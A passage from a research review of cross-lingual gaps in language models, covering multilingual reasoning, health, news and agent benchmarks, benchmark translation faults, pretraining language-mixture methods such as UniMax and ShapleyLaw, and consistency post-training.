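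This design makes translation errors unlikely. Each puzzle needs about five sentence templates, which native speakers checked, and codes such as A1234 replace people's names. Jain and colleagues also took the puzzles with the largest gaps in two of the models and translated the versions in the worst-performing languages back into English. The models did about as well on these translations as on the original English puzzles.

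Four models, tested in English and six other languages, solved nearly every short puzzle and almost none of the longest ones. Their results differed between languages on puzzles of intermediate length. In a puzzle about which keys lead from one room to another, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 86% of the English versions and 32% of the Hindi ones when there were around 670 rooms. The four models are either larger than the ones covered in this report or of undisclosed size.

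That is the largest difference at any length. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy was 53% in English and 30% in Hindi.

Small errors that accumulate would produce this pattern. Suppose a model handles each step correctly 99.9% of the time in English and 99.5% of the time in Hindi, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong:

| Steps | All steps correct in English (%) | All steps correct in Hindi (%) |
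|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 95 |
| 200 | 82 | 37 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0 |

The difference per step is the same throughout, but a test would show a large gap only at the middle length.

XLGoBench's results are harder to divide into Kang and colleagues' stages. A model that solves short Hindi puzzles must understand their sentences, but in a long puzzle it has to find the right sentence again and again. Jain and colleagues saw models quote the original text and then continue reasoning in English. An error at that point is a failure of understanding that happens during reasoning.

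A model might avoid the problem by translating the whole puzzle first and then working only from the translation, but none of the four models did so consistently. Longer thinking was not a reliable solution either. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and puzzle, the length of the reasoning trace had no clear relationship with the size of the gap.

Models did not always do best in English. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did up to 25 points better in Chinese on a puzzle about the shortest path between two people. Several combinations of puzzle and model showed no clear gap between languages. The largest gaps were generally in Tamil and Telugu, and Jain and colleagues suggest that limited training data may be the cause.

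### Errors in a widely used mathematics test

Faults in the original version of MGSM made the gaps between languages look much larger than they were. GPT-5, for example, scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French, a language with plenty of training data. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that faults in the test caused most of this difference.

Some translations had changed the problem. One English question stated that a glass costs $5, but that "every second glass" costs only 60% of the price. The German version gave the discount to "each additional glass". For 16 glasses, the calculations are

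English: 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64

German: 1 × $5 + 15 × $3 = $50

A model that understood the German perfectly would answer $50, which would be marked wrong on the test. Kang and colleagues' method could misclassify this as a failure of understanding, because the model might give the answer marked as correct once it had the English original.

The program that read the models' answers caused other errors. In French, "2.000" can mean two thousand, but the program treated the dot as a decimal point and recorded the answer as 2. Reading the numbers correctly raised GPT-5's score in French from 80.0% to 90.0%, and correcting the questions raised it to 98.4%. Gemma 3 27B often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali numerals, which the original program did not handle properly. Its score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after both corrections.

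The corrections nearly removed the gap for the strongest models that Peter and colleagues tested in 2025, but not for several smaller or weaker ones:

| Model | Gap between English and the weakest language before (points) | After (points) | Weakest language after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 0.8 | Bengali and French |
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | French and Swahili |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 | 1.6 | Thai |
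| GPT-5 Nano | 17.6 | 7.6 | Telugu |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.2 | 8.8 | Bengali |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.4 | 12.0 | Swahili |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.0 | 18.4 | Swahili |

The correction method partly guarantees high scores for the strongest models. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models got wrong in a given language, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and tested whether models could now solve them. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the question. This removes real errors, but it may also have simplified some questions that were merely difficult. The scores are also so close to 100% that the test can no longer detect small differences in ability.

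The same faults probably explain the odd German result in Kang and colleagues' study. *PolyMath* took all its easiest problems from MGSM. German accuracy on these problems rose only from 88.0% to 89.6% between Qwen3 4B and 14B, and adding an English translation raised it by less than three points at any size. Because the faulty German question stayed in the prompt alongside the translation, the model had two conflicting versions of some problems. Peter and colleagues' corrections raised German scores by about 5 to 7 points in every model they tested. Much of the 8.5-point gap that the formula assigns mainly to reasoning could therefore come from faults in the questions.

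This objection applies much less to the Swahili result. The corrections raised Swahili scores by about 3 to 7 points, while the English translation raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy by almost 59 points. Even if the full gain from the corrections were subtracted from Kang and colleagues' figure, a failure to understand Swahili would still account for most of the gap.

Peter and colleagues tested no open model with fewer than 12 billion parameters. However, Bajpai and colleagues found a large gap in Gemma 3 1B using the corrected problems, so the known translation errors cannot explain it. Peter and colleagues suggest that weaker models may be less able to transfer their reasoning between languages or may have been pretrained on too little non-English text, but they did not test either explanation.

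## Consequences for people who use different languages

A wrong answer harms someone only if they believe it, act on it and end up worse off. Research on language differences mostly measures the answers, not what people do with them. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on multilingual medical models and found no evidence on whether people fare better when a model gives the same answer in every language or when it adapts the answer to local practice. Error rates in health, news and other important uses are therefore evidence of risk, but not of actual harm.

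### Health questions

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HealMed*, tested 14 models on 1,000 medical examples in nine languages. Two medical experts who were fluent in English and the other language checked every translation. Most of the examples asked the model to choose an answer from a list or to judge whether one medical statement follows from another. On these, average accuracy was lower than in English by the following amounts:

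| Language | Loss compared with English (points) |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish and Portuguese | 2.1–3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the model. The five commercial models averaged 79% to 84% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while none of the others exceeded 60%. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B were both about 65% accurate overall, but Gemma did 9.7 points worse in those three languages than in the other six, and Qwen did 26.8 points worse. Little Zulu text is available to any developer, so the difference between Gemma and Qwen must come from how their developers used that text or from other parts of training.

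Translation errors probably explain only a small part of the loss in Zulu. The experts' corrections moved the models' scores up or down by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu and 3.8 in Swahili.

Ten of the models also wrote answers in their own words, which another model scored from 1 to 5. In English, 10.3% of answers scored below 3, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Many of these answers misused medical terms, and some were in the wrong language. The scores are less reliable than the accuracy figures because Chen and colleagues compared the judging model with medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Agreement was good in Thai but poor in Japanese, where the judging model gave much lower scores than the experts.

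Nearly all the open models in *HealMed* have at least 27 billion parameters. Smaller models may lose much more outside English. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) reports a manual check of answers to factual questions, in which Llama 3.1 8B's answers contained 94% of the expected keywords in English, 51% in Hindi and 27% in Hebrew. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 97%, 77% and 69%.

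The pattern is less clear in chatbots that people already use. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini gave in English and Arabic to questions from patients with diabetes. About 77% of the answers in each language fully followed medical guidelines. Advice that was harmful or contradicted the guidelines appeared in 11 of 138 English answers and 19 of 138 Arabic answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The study did not follow any patients, so it did not measure whether the advice harmed anyone.

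Some medical answers should differ between countries, although how a drug works is the same in every language. Bui and colleagues point out that American osteoporosis guidelines use a fracture-risk tool with about 10 variables, while the tool used in German-speaking countries has more than 50. They also describe an Indian health chatbot that lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. A test that translates English questions but keeps the English answers can count such differences as errors.

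### News, elections and public rules

For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day news over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from BBC services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and the chatbots could search the web. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages.

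The events took place after the models' training data ended, so the gap cannot be due to these facts missing from the pretraining text. Suzgun and colleagues mainly blame web search. In 71.5% of all errors, the chatbot had found either no relevant source or one with different details. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap also arose because the BBC's Hindi service covered more local news, which was harder for the chatbots in every language.

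Some of these errors may not have misled anyone. For example, one question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English sources gave 10–12%, possibly for a different period or group. An answer based on the English sources counted as wrong, even though it may have been correct.

Differences can also come from software that a company adds around the model. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) examined how often Microsoft's Copilot restricted its answers to questions about elections. For the European Union elections, it did so for 93% of prompts in English and 23% in Greek. For the US elections, the rates were 96% in English and 20% in German. German has more pages in Common Crawl than any language except English and Russian, so a shortage of training text is unlikely to explain the gap.

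#### Whose rules apply?

People who live abroad often ask about local rules in their first language. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, in English and Chinese, about subjects such as taxes and unemployment insurance. The prompts did not name a country, and Wang and Suresh recorded which country's rules each answer assumed.

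In all seven models, including three with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the language of the prompt strongly affected which country's rules the answers assumed. Llama 3.1 8B assumed American rules in 49.4% of its English answers and 2.2% of its Chinese ones. Qwen3.5 9B assumed China's rules in 68.3% of its Chinese answers and 3.3% of its English ones. Most of the remaining answers were general or compared several countries. When told to give a single answer, the seven models together assumed American rules 74.5% of the time in English and China's rules 53.3% of the time in Chinese.

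A Chinese speaker in Canada who asks about unemployment insurance could get a fluent and accurate description of China's system instead of Canada's. Training on more Chinese text might not help, because Chinese text about public services may mostly describe China. Wang and Suresh could not separate the effect of this skew in the training data from the effects of post-training, the wording of the translations or hidden instructions from the companies.

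The researchers also did not measure whether users notice the mistake. They cite a news report about accountants in Canada who had to correct AI tax advice based on American rules. The report shows a similar error in real use, but not that the language of the question caused it.

### Moral judgments

Different answers to a moral question are harder to call errors. If Hindi speakers and English speakers judge a dilemma differently, a model could reasonably do the same. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such differences between speakers explain why models' answers differ between languages. The study asked 13 open models to reason step by step about whether an action was permissible. The models had 2 to 70 billion parameters, and eight had fewer than 10 billion.

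Two of the four question sets were translations from English and one was a translation from Chinese. The fourth, UniMoral, has judgments from people in each of the six languages. A model that adapted to each community's values should agree with Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as it agrees with English speakers in English. The models did not. These are their scores on UniMoral, where 1 means full agreement with the majority of people who answered in that language:

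| Language | Agreement (weighted F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Legitimate differences in values cannot explain the low Hindi score, because the Hindi judgments already reflect them. But the score does not prove that the models reason badly about morality in Hindi. The models may have misread the dilemmas or favoured one option regardless of content. If two answers were equally common, a model that always gave the same one would score 0.33. Speakers of some languages may also agree less with each other, which would make the majority's judgment harder to predict.

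The explanations varied less than the judgments. Farid and colleagues used another model to classify Qwen3.5 27B's explanations. In five languages, the explanations were based mostly on the consequences of an action. In Hindi, they were based more on duty, which earlier research associates with South Asian moral thinking. However, the values that Hindi speakers reported in a questionnaire did not predict the models' choices in Hindi. A model's explanations can therefore fit a cultural expectation even when its judgments do not match those of people who speak the language.

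The link to training data is uncertain. Farid and colleagues searched OLMo 2 32B's training data for phrases from the model's answers. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, but only about 3% of the words in the English answers were direct matches. They acknowledge that a match does not show that a document caused a judgment. They also did not vary the amount of text in each language, so the English advantage could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

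### Sources in the language of the question

A chatbot that searches for documents can favour a language both when it chooses which documents to read and when it writes the answer. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, tested the two stages separately. They invented a festival and a war so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. They then created 170 documents about these events in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, some of which contradicted each other.

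In the search stage, eight embedding models ranked the documents by similarity to the question. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question. If language had made no difference, the figure would have been about 20%.

For the writing stage, chat models received two documents in different languages with different accounts. Their answers followed the document in the language of the question 42% of the time and the other document 30% of the time. Only 9% included information from both. The preference was strongest for broad requests such as "tell me everything about the festival", where 57% of answers followed the document in the language of the question and 25% followed the other. It almost disappeared when the question asked for a fact that only one document contained. Users can therefore get information from a source in another language by asking for it directly,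 but they need to know what to ask for.

When neither document was in the language of the question, the models used English documents most often (49%) and Arabic ones least often (40%). Sharma and colleagues connect this to the amount of text available in each language. The search models fit that explanation less well. Two models from Voyage favoured Arabic documents for questions in all four other languages. A version trained further to follow instructions favoured English documents for German and Chinese questions, so later training can change which language a system prefers.

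#### Missing and conflicting facts on Wikipedia

Real sources often differ because one lacks a fact that another has. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected recent facts that appeared in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia articles but not in the corresponding English articles. They gave each of eight models both articles and asked the same question in English and in the other language. Each fact was newer than the model's training data, and the model could not answer the question without the articles.

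The larger models usually found the fact regardless of the question's language. Three models with 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse) answered correctly 12 to 18 percentage points less often when the question was in English. English speakers were at a disadvantage in this case, even though English has the most training text.

The effect was much larger when the articles disagreed. Ki and colleagues inserted a false detail into the English article, such as a different date or name. On average, the models gave the original fact 55.7 points more often when asked in the other language than when asked in English. The researchers then reversed the roles, so that the English article had the original fact and the other article had the false one:

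| Model | Original fact given when asked in English (%) | Original fact given when asked in the other language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.6 | 28.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 69.4 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5 | 20.4 |

The models mostly followed the article in the language of the question, whether or not that language was English. A general preference for English would not produce this pattern. Ki and colleagues also found no significant link between pretraining and the preference for the question's language, although in the three small models this preference was strongest for low-resource languages such as Bengali and weakest for French.

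A small amount of further training nearly removed the preference, reducing Llama's gap from 63.0 to 1.5 points on cases where it had shown a preference. But the method needs examples with the right answer already marked. When sources really disagree, it would often be better for the model to report both accounts.

### Tasks carried out by AI agents

An AI agent that misunderstands a request can act on the mistake, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. They translated the tasks and the phone's contents from English into ten languages, including Hindi, Japanese, Turkish and Spanish. All seven agents in the main test did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points when they had three attempts at each task.

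The researchers also compared four sizes of Qwen3.5, with one attempt per task. Three are mixture-of-experts models. The success rates below follow from the published averages and gaps:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Parameters used per token | Success in English (%) | Average success in ten other languages (%) | Gap (points) | Success relative to English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 3 billion | 17.9 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 55 |
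| 122B | 10 billion | 19.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 62 |
| 27B | 27 billion | 27.6 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 62 |
| 397B | 17 billion | 31.6 | 18.9 | 12.7 | 60 |

Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the gap between English and other languages does not close as models grow. This is correct when the gap is measured in percentage points, and it matters to a Hindi speaker whose agent fails more often than an English speaker's. But success in the other languages nearly doubled and stayed at roughly the same fraction of success in English. As with Gemma 3 on academic questions, the wider gap is therefore not evidence that larger models are worse at transfer between languages.

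These results don't cover models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, which the researchers left out because they could not reliably use the apps. The amount of training text in a language does not predict the results well. The largest Qwen3.5 model succeeded in 10.0% of tasks in Japanese and 9.2% in Hindi, even though Japanese is one of the best-represented languages on the web.

To find the causes, Caciolai and colleagues examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.7. They attributed about 55% of its gap to the model, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the system that checked the results. Human reviewers agreed with the classification in 128 of 140 cases.

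A faulty translation can be hard to distinguish from a model's mistake. In one task, the user asked the agent to "delete my contact from the US", but the phone had two American contacts. In English, the singular "contact" showed that the user meant only one, and Claude asked which. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark nouns as singular or plural, and in those languages Claude deleted both contacts. The researchers counted this as a translation fault, but a person who naturally phrased the request that way in Japanese could lose both contacts.

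## Changing the mix of languages in pretraining

Developers can change how much of each language a model is trained on without adding new text. For example, repeating the Tamil text raises Tamil's share of the training data. Developers can also collect more text, translate some from English, or filter out low-quality text. Research on these methods mostly reports prediction error or accuracy in each language, not whether a model's answers agree.

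### Temperature sampling

The usual way to even out the shares is temperature sampling. The probability that the next training passage is in language i is

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / (p₁^(1/τ) + … + pₙ^(1/τ))

where p is a language's natural share of the corpus and τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 keeps the natural shares, and higher temperatures bring them closer to equal.

Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens has three languages with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. With τ = 3.3, raising these shares to the power 1/τ gives 0.969, 0.482 and 0.248, which add up to 1.698. The smallest language's new share is 0.248 / 1.698, or about 14.6%, and the other two get 57% and 28%. If training also lasts for 100 billion tokens, the model trains on 14.6 billion tokens of a language that has only 1 billion, so it goes through the same text nearly 15 times.

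*UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) examines mC4, a web corpus in which English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba. At a sampling temperature of τ = 3.33, which was used for mT5 and XLM-R, training on a trillion tokens would repeat the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times.

### Why repeated text is worth less

When a model first trains on a text, what it learns also helps it predict other text in the same language. On later passes, it already predicts much of the text, and more of the remaining improvement comes from memorising particular passages. Eventually the model overfits, meaning its error on new text rises while its error on the training text keeps falling.

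Larger models memorise more easily. Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes at τ = 3.33 and measured their error on new Yoruba text. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, clearly overfitted, while the smallest showed no obvious overfitting until it was trained for longer.

Their method, UniMax, limits repetition directly:

1. Start with the language that has the least text.
2. Divide the remaining training budget equally among the remaining languages.
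3. If the language's equal part would require more than N passes through its text, give it only N passes. Otherwise, give it the equal part.
4. Subtract this amount from the budget and move on to the next language.

In the example above, an equal share is 33.3 billion tokens. With a limit of five passes, the smallest language gets only 5 billion, which leaves 95 billion for the other two. Half of that is 47.5 billion, but the middle language reaches its limit at 45 billion, so the largest gets the remaining 50 billion.

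| Natural share (%) | Share at τ = 3.3 (%) | Passes | Share with UniMax (%) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 57 | 0.6 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 28 | 3.2 | 45 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 14.6 | 5 | 5 |

Chung and colleagues tested the models on TyDi QA, a set of questions in nine languages. UniMax had the highest average at every model size, but not by much. In a longer run with the smallest model, UniMax scored 83.1, compared with 82.8 at τ = 3.33 and 81.2 with natural shares. English made up 47.7% of training with natural shares and about 1% with UniMax, yet the English score was only about 1% higher with natural shares.

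These results cannot show whether the models became more consistent. Native speakers wrote the TyDi QA questions separately in each language, so there are no matching answers to compare.

### How often to repeat scarce text

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,000 training runs, on models with 101 million to 805 million parameters, to look for the best number of passes. In their main experiment, they limited German to 50 million to 1 billion tokens and mixed it with unlimited English.

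Their formula starts from the total number of training tokens D, the number of different German tokens U, and German's share of training h. The number of passes is r = hD / U. Repeated German counts as

G = U × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

tokens of new German, where r₁ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If r₁ were 10, five passes would be worth 4.3 first passes, 15 would be worth 8.5, and 100 would be worth only 11. The predicted error in German is

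error = E + A / [(1 − h)D + vG]^α + γh

where v is the value of a German token relative to an English one. Sedova and colleagues fit E, A, α, γ, v and r₁ to completed training runs. They then try different values of h and choose the one with the lowest predicted error.

In the experiments, the best number of passes increased with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Earlier research on training with a single repeated source had suggested a limit of about four. The number is probably higher here because the English part of the mixture keeps adding new text, which slows overfitting. With 50 million German tokens, the best German share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. The larger model trained for about five times as long, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes. French and Swahili followed the same pattern.

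Fifteen passes, as in the temperature example, may therefore be reasonable, while 100 is probably wasteful.

The formula is better for choosing a mixture at a model size that researchers have already tested than for predicting the best mixture for a larger model. At tested sizes, the best mixture would have reached the same error with a median of 26% fewer tokens than the formula's choice, and 88% fewer than the choice of a formula that counts repeated text as new. But when Sedova and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and applied it to the 539-million-parameter one, the best mixture would have used 58% fewer tokens than the formula's choice for German and at least 94% fewer for French and Swahili. They attribute the French and Swahili failures to the narrow range of language shares tested at that size.

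The formula also cannot reproduce overfitting within a run. When German's share is fixed, the predicted error always falls with more training, but the measured error sometimes rose.

### ShapleyLaw: choosing shares for many languages

A mixture of ten languages involves many more choices, because text in each language affects the model's error in the others. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures these effects with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are languages and the result is a reduction in error. To find how much Japanese helps Chinese, for example, one would train models on every possible group of languages and average how much adding Japanese lowers the error in Chinese.

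Training a separate model on every combination of ten languages would take 1,023 models. Cao and colleagues instead train one small model on all ten and check at each step whether, for example, the parameter change from the Japanese text also lowers the error in Chinese. They add up these effects over training and rescale the totals so that the most helpful language for Chinese has a value of 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1. Unlike the ATLAS transfer scores, these values are never negative, so a harmful language just has a low value.

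The support for language j is the average of these values, weighted by each language's share of the mixture:

Θⱼ = p₁φ₁ⱼ + p₂φ₂ⱼ + … + pₙφₙⱼ

where p is a language's share and φᵢⱼ is the value of language i for language j. The predicted error is

Lⱼ = (Eⱼ + Aⱼ / N^αⱼ + Bⱼ / D^βⱼ) × Θⱼ^(−γⱼ)

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other six quantities come from fitting the formula to completed runs.

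Suppose the values for Chinese are 1 from Chinese, 0.5 from Japanese and 0.2 from Spanish. A mixture of 50% Chinese, 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese gives a support of 0.60. Swapping the Spanish and Japanese shares raises it to 0.75, so the formula predicts a lower error in Chinese. Cao and colleagues trained models on these two mixtures, and the one with more Japanese did considerably better in Chinese.

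They then searched for the mixture with the lowest total error across the ten languages and used it to train a model with 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table shows four of the ten shares:

| Mixture | English (%) | Chinese (%) | French (%) | Malay (%) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in FineWeb-2, with English added | 80.6 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 27.13 |
| Shares in Common Crawl | 61.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 25.49 |
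| Temperature sampling (τ = 2) | 13.2 | 19.1 | 12.6 | 2.4 | 24.68 |
| Equal shares | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 24.44 |
| ShapleyLaw | 26.0 | 20.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.11 |

ShapleyLaw's mixture did best, but most of the improvement over the natural language shares came from making the shares equal. Moving from equal shares to ShapleyLaw's mixture lowered perplexity by about 3% on average. A mixture that Cao and colleagues chose with the ATLAS law did worse than equal shares, with a perplexity of 25.35.

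The choice of goal matters more than these differences. Cao and colleagues used the method to maximise average accuracy across five languages on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. The method chose 95.7% English, 4% Croatian and 0.1% each of German, French and Spanish. This mixture scored 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares and 35.5% for a mixture with 90.3% English. A developer who cares about German should therefore not rely on the average.

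Each of the ten languages had at least 12 billion tokens available, so the experiments do not cover languages with very little text. The search can limit a language's share to the text available, but it does not account for text becoming less useful as it is repeated. Predictions remained accurate in models with 3.2 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues measured error and accuracy but not consistency, and a mixture chosen for consistency might differ from both of theirs.

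### New native text

The most direct remedy for scarcity is more text in the language. In the experiments with limited German, Sedova and colleagues' 539-million-parameter model averaged 38.8% on seven tests translated into German with 50 million unique German tokens, and 42.6% with a billion. Twenty times as much text raised the average by less than four points, even with the best number of passes over the data in each case.

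Adding English text can partly make up for a shortage of text in another language. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models of 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters on 200 million Arabic tokens, with and without English. English did not help the smallest model, but it helped more as the models grew, and the best share of Arabic in the mix fell from 33% to 10%.

The benefit of adding English to the Arabic training data depends on how it is measured. For the largest model, adding English lowered prediction error in Arabic about as much as tripling the Arabic text would have. On science questions translated into Arabic, it improved results as much as having about eight times the Arabic text, or 13 times when training settings were tuned for each model size. The difference is probably because the English text contains facts that the 200 million tokens of Arabic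 do not, and prediction error barely reflects those facts. A developer who looked only at prediction error would therefore underestimate the benefit of adding English.

The 13-fold figure, equivalent to 2.7 billion Arabic tokens, comes from a fitted curve and is probably somewhat high. In the direct comparison, the best mixed model answered 41.4% of the Arabic questions correctly, 0.6 points below a model trained on 2 billion different Arabic tokens and no English.

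The best score on the same questions in English was 57.7%, so adding English also left many facts that the model could give in English but not in Arabic. Jeha and colleagues, and Sedova and colleagues in their German and English tests, could have counted how often the answers in the two languages agreed, but they reported only error and accuracy.

Oji and colleagues' experiment with Persian suggests that new native text is likely to improve consistency most where it states facts that would otherwise appear only in the English training data.

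### Machine-translated text

Translation can supply those facts in bulk. Unlike word-wise translation, which rewrites Arabic with English tokens, it produces ordinary text in the other language.

According to *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), earlier studies consistently found that pretraining on translated text worked about as well as pretraining on native text. It was unclear whether this would hold for larger models.

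In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. The Irish translation is 153 times as large as the Irish portion of HPLT 3.0, a large open collection of native text. They then trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated or native text.

Across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations reached the final score of the models trained on native text after about 28 billion tokens, 72% fewer than the native models used. By the end of training, they scored about 15% higher. But the English source had passed a stricter quality filter than the native text, which could explain the whole gain. Many of the tests are also translated from English, so they may favour models trained on translated English. Idahl and colleagues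 acknowledge both problems.

Models trained on native Norwegian text did better at completing Norwegian idioms and at quizzes from the national broadcaster, while those trained on translated text did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests. Native text also seemed to produce more fluent writing. In 482 blind comparisons, people preferred the models trained on native text in five of six languages, but some languages had few comparisons, and a language model acting as judge found no such difference.

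Models trained on text from three different translation systems got almost identical scores on Swedish multiple-choice tests, but the judging model rated their writing as more fluent when the better systems had translated the text. The experiments did not test the languages with the least text, where translation systems are likely to make more mistakes.

Translated corpora could plausibly improve consistency, because they state the same facts in every language. A model could learn each fact in each language, even if no knowledge transferred between languages. A mistranslated name or number would reduce consistency. Idahl and colleagues did not measure agreement between languages, so neither effect has been shown.

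### Filtering for quality

Quality filters score documents and keep only the best. Many languages have too little good text to train such a filter, as *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) points out. To work around this shortage, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with an English filter, and trained a small network to predict the scores from the original text.

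They kept the top 10% of documents in each language. These are average scores on nine tests with one of their two filters, which favours educational text:

| Model size | Training on the selected text | Unfiltered (%) | Filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | All 100 billion tokens | 38.5 | 41.4 |
| 3 billion | Last 50 billion tokens | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| 8 billion | Last 63 billion tokens | 52.9 | 53.2 |

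The larger models received the filtered text only at the end of training, so their smaller gains do not show that filtering matters less as models grow. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two English science tests account for about three fifths of the average gain. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in many languages, the score rose by only one point.

Filters can remove local content if they favour text that resembles English textbooks. Sabolčec and colleagues found little sign of this when they compared their filter with one trained on multilingual examples. The 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on a test of cultural knowledge when the filter was trained only on English (59.3% compared with 61.6%). That test did not include a model trained on unfiltered text, so it cannot show what filtering itself removes. The small gain on INCLUDE is somewhat reassuring.

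What counts as quality also depends on the filter's examples. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) aims for structured, knowledge-rich text. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) suggests that the first paper's use of exam questions as examples selects text for particular tests rather than for general quality.

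Simple filtering rules can also remove too much text. *FineWeb2* (2025) adapted its thresholds to each language and rejected some settings because a single rule would have removed over 75% of the text in at least one language. Some filtering is still necessary. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi.

For a language with little text, a strict filter also increases repetition. Keeping a tenth of 500 million tokens leaves 50 million, and each must be repeated ten times as often to keep the language's share of the training mix. Sedova and colleagues tested this trade-off in English. After 30 billion training tokens, the error was 2.80 when the scarce part of the mix was the top 1% of documents, and 2.33 when it was a larger set ranked just below them. A looser filter is therefore probably better for low-resource languages.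 None of these filtering experiments measured whether answers agreed across languages.

### Parallel text before post-training

von Rad and colleagues did measure consistency after a change to the pretraining data. They briefly continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on parallel data, then trained the models to answer factual questions more consistently. The extra pretraining helped the English-dominant OLMo slightly but harmed the multilingual Qwen. One possible reason is that Qwen had already learned many of the connections that parallel text provides, so a short run on a narrow set of texts had more to disturb than to add.

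## Training a model to give consistent answers across languages

Pretraining does not require a model to give the same answer in every language. Developers can add this goal in post-training, using a few hundred to tens of thousands of questions. Some methods make the model's internal representation of a question more like that of the English version. Others train the model to prefer one particular answer in every language. Direct consistency optimization (DCO) aligns the probabilities of all candidate answers across languages, including the unlikely ones.

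### Direct consistency optimization

*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* introduced DCO. The method needs the same questions and candidate answers in two languages, but not the correct answers. It keeps a fixed copy of the original model and combines that model's probabilities in the two languages:

new probability in language 1 ∝ p₁ × p₂^β₁

new probability in language 2 ∝ p₂ × p₁^β₂

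Here, p₁ and p₂ are the original probabilities of an answer and its translation, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The strengths β₁ and β₂ set how far the probabilities in each language move towards those in the other.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Canada in English and Chinese, and both strengths are 1:

| Answer | English before (%) | Chinese before (%) | Product | Both languages after (%) |
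|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 80 | 30 | 0.24 | 77 |
| Toronto | 10 | 60 | 0.06 | 19 |
| Montreal | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 3 |

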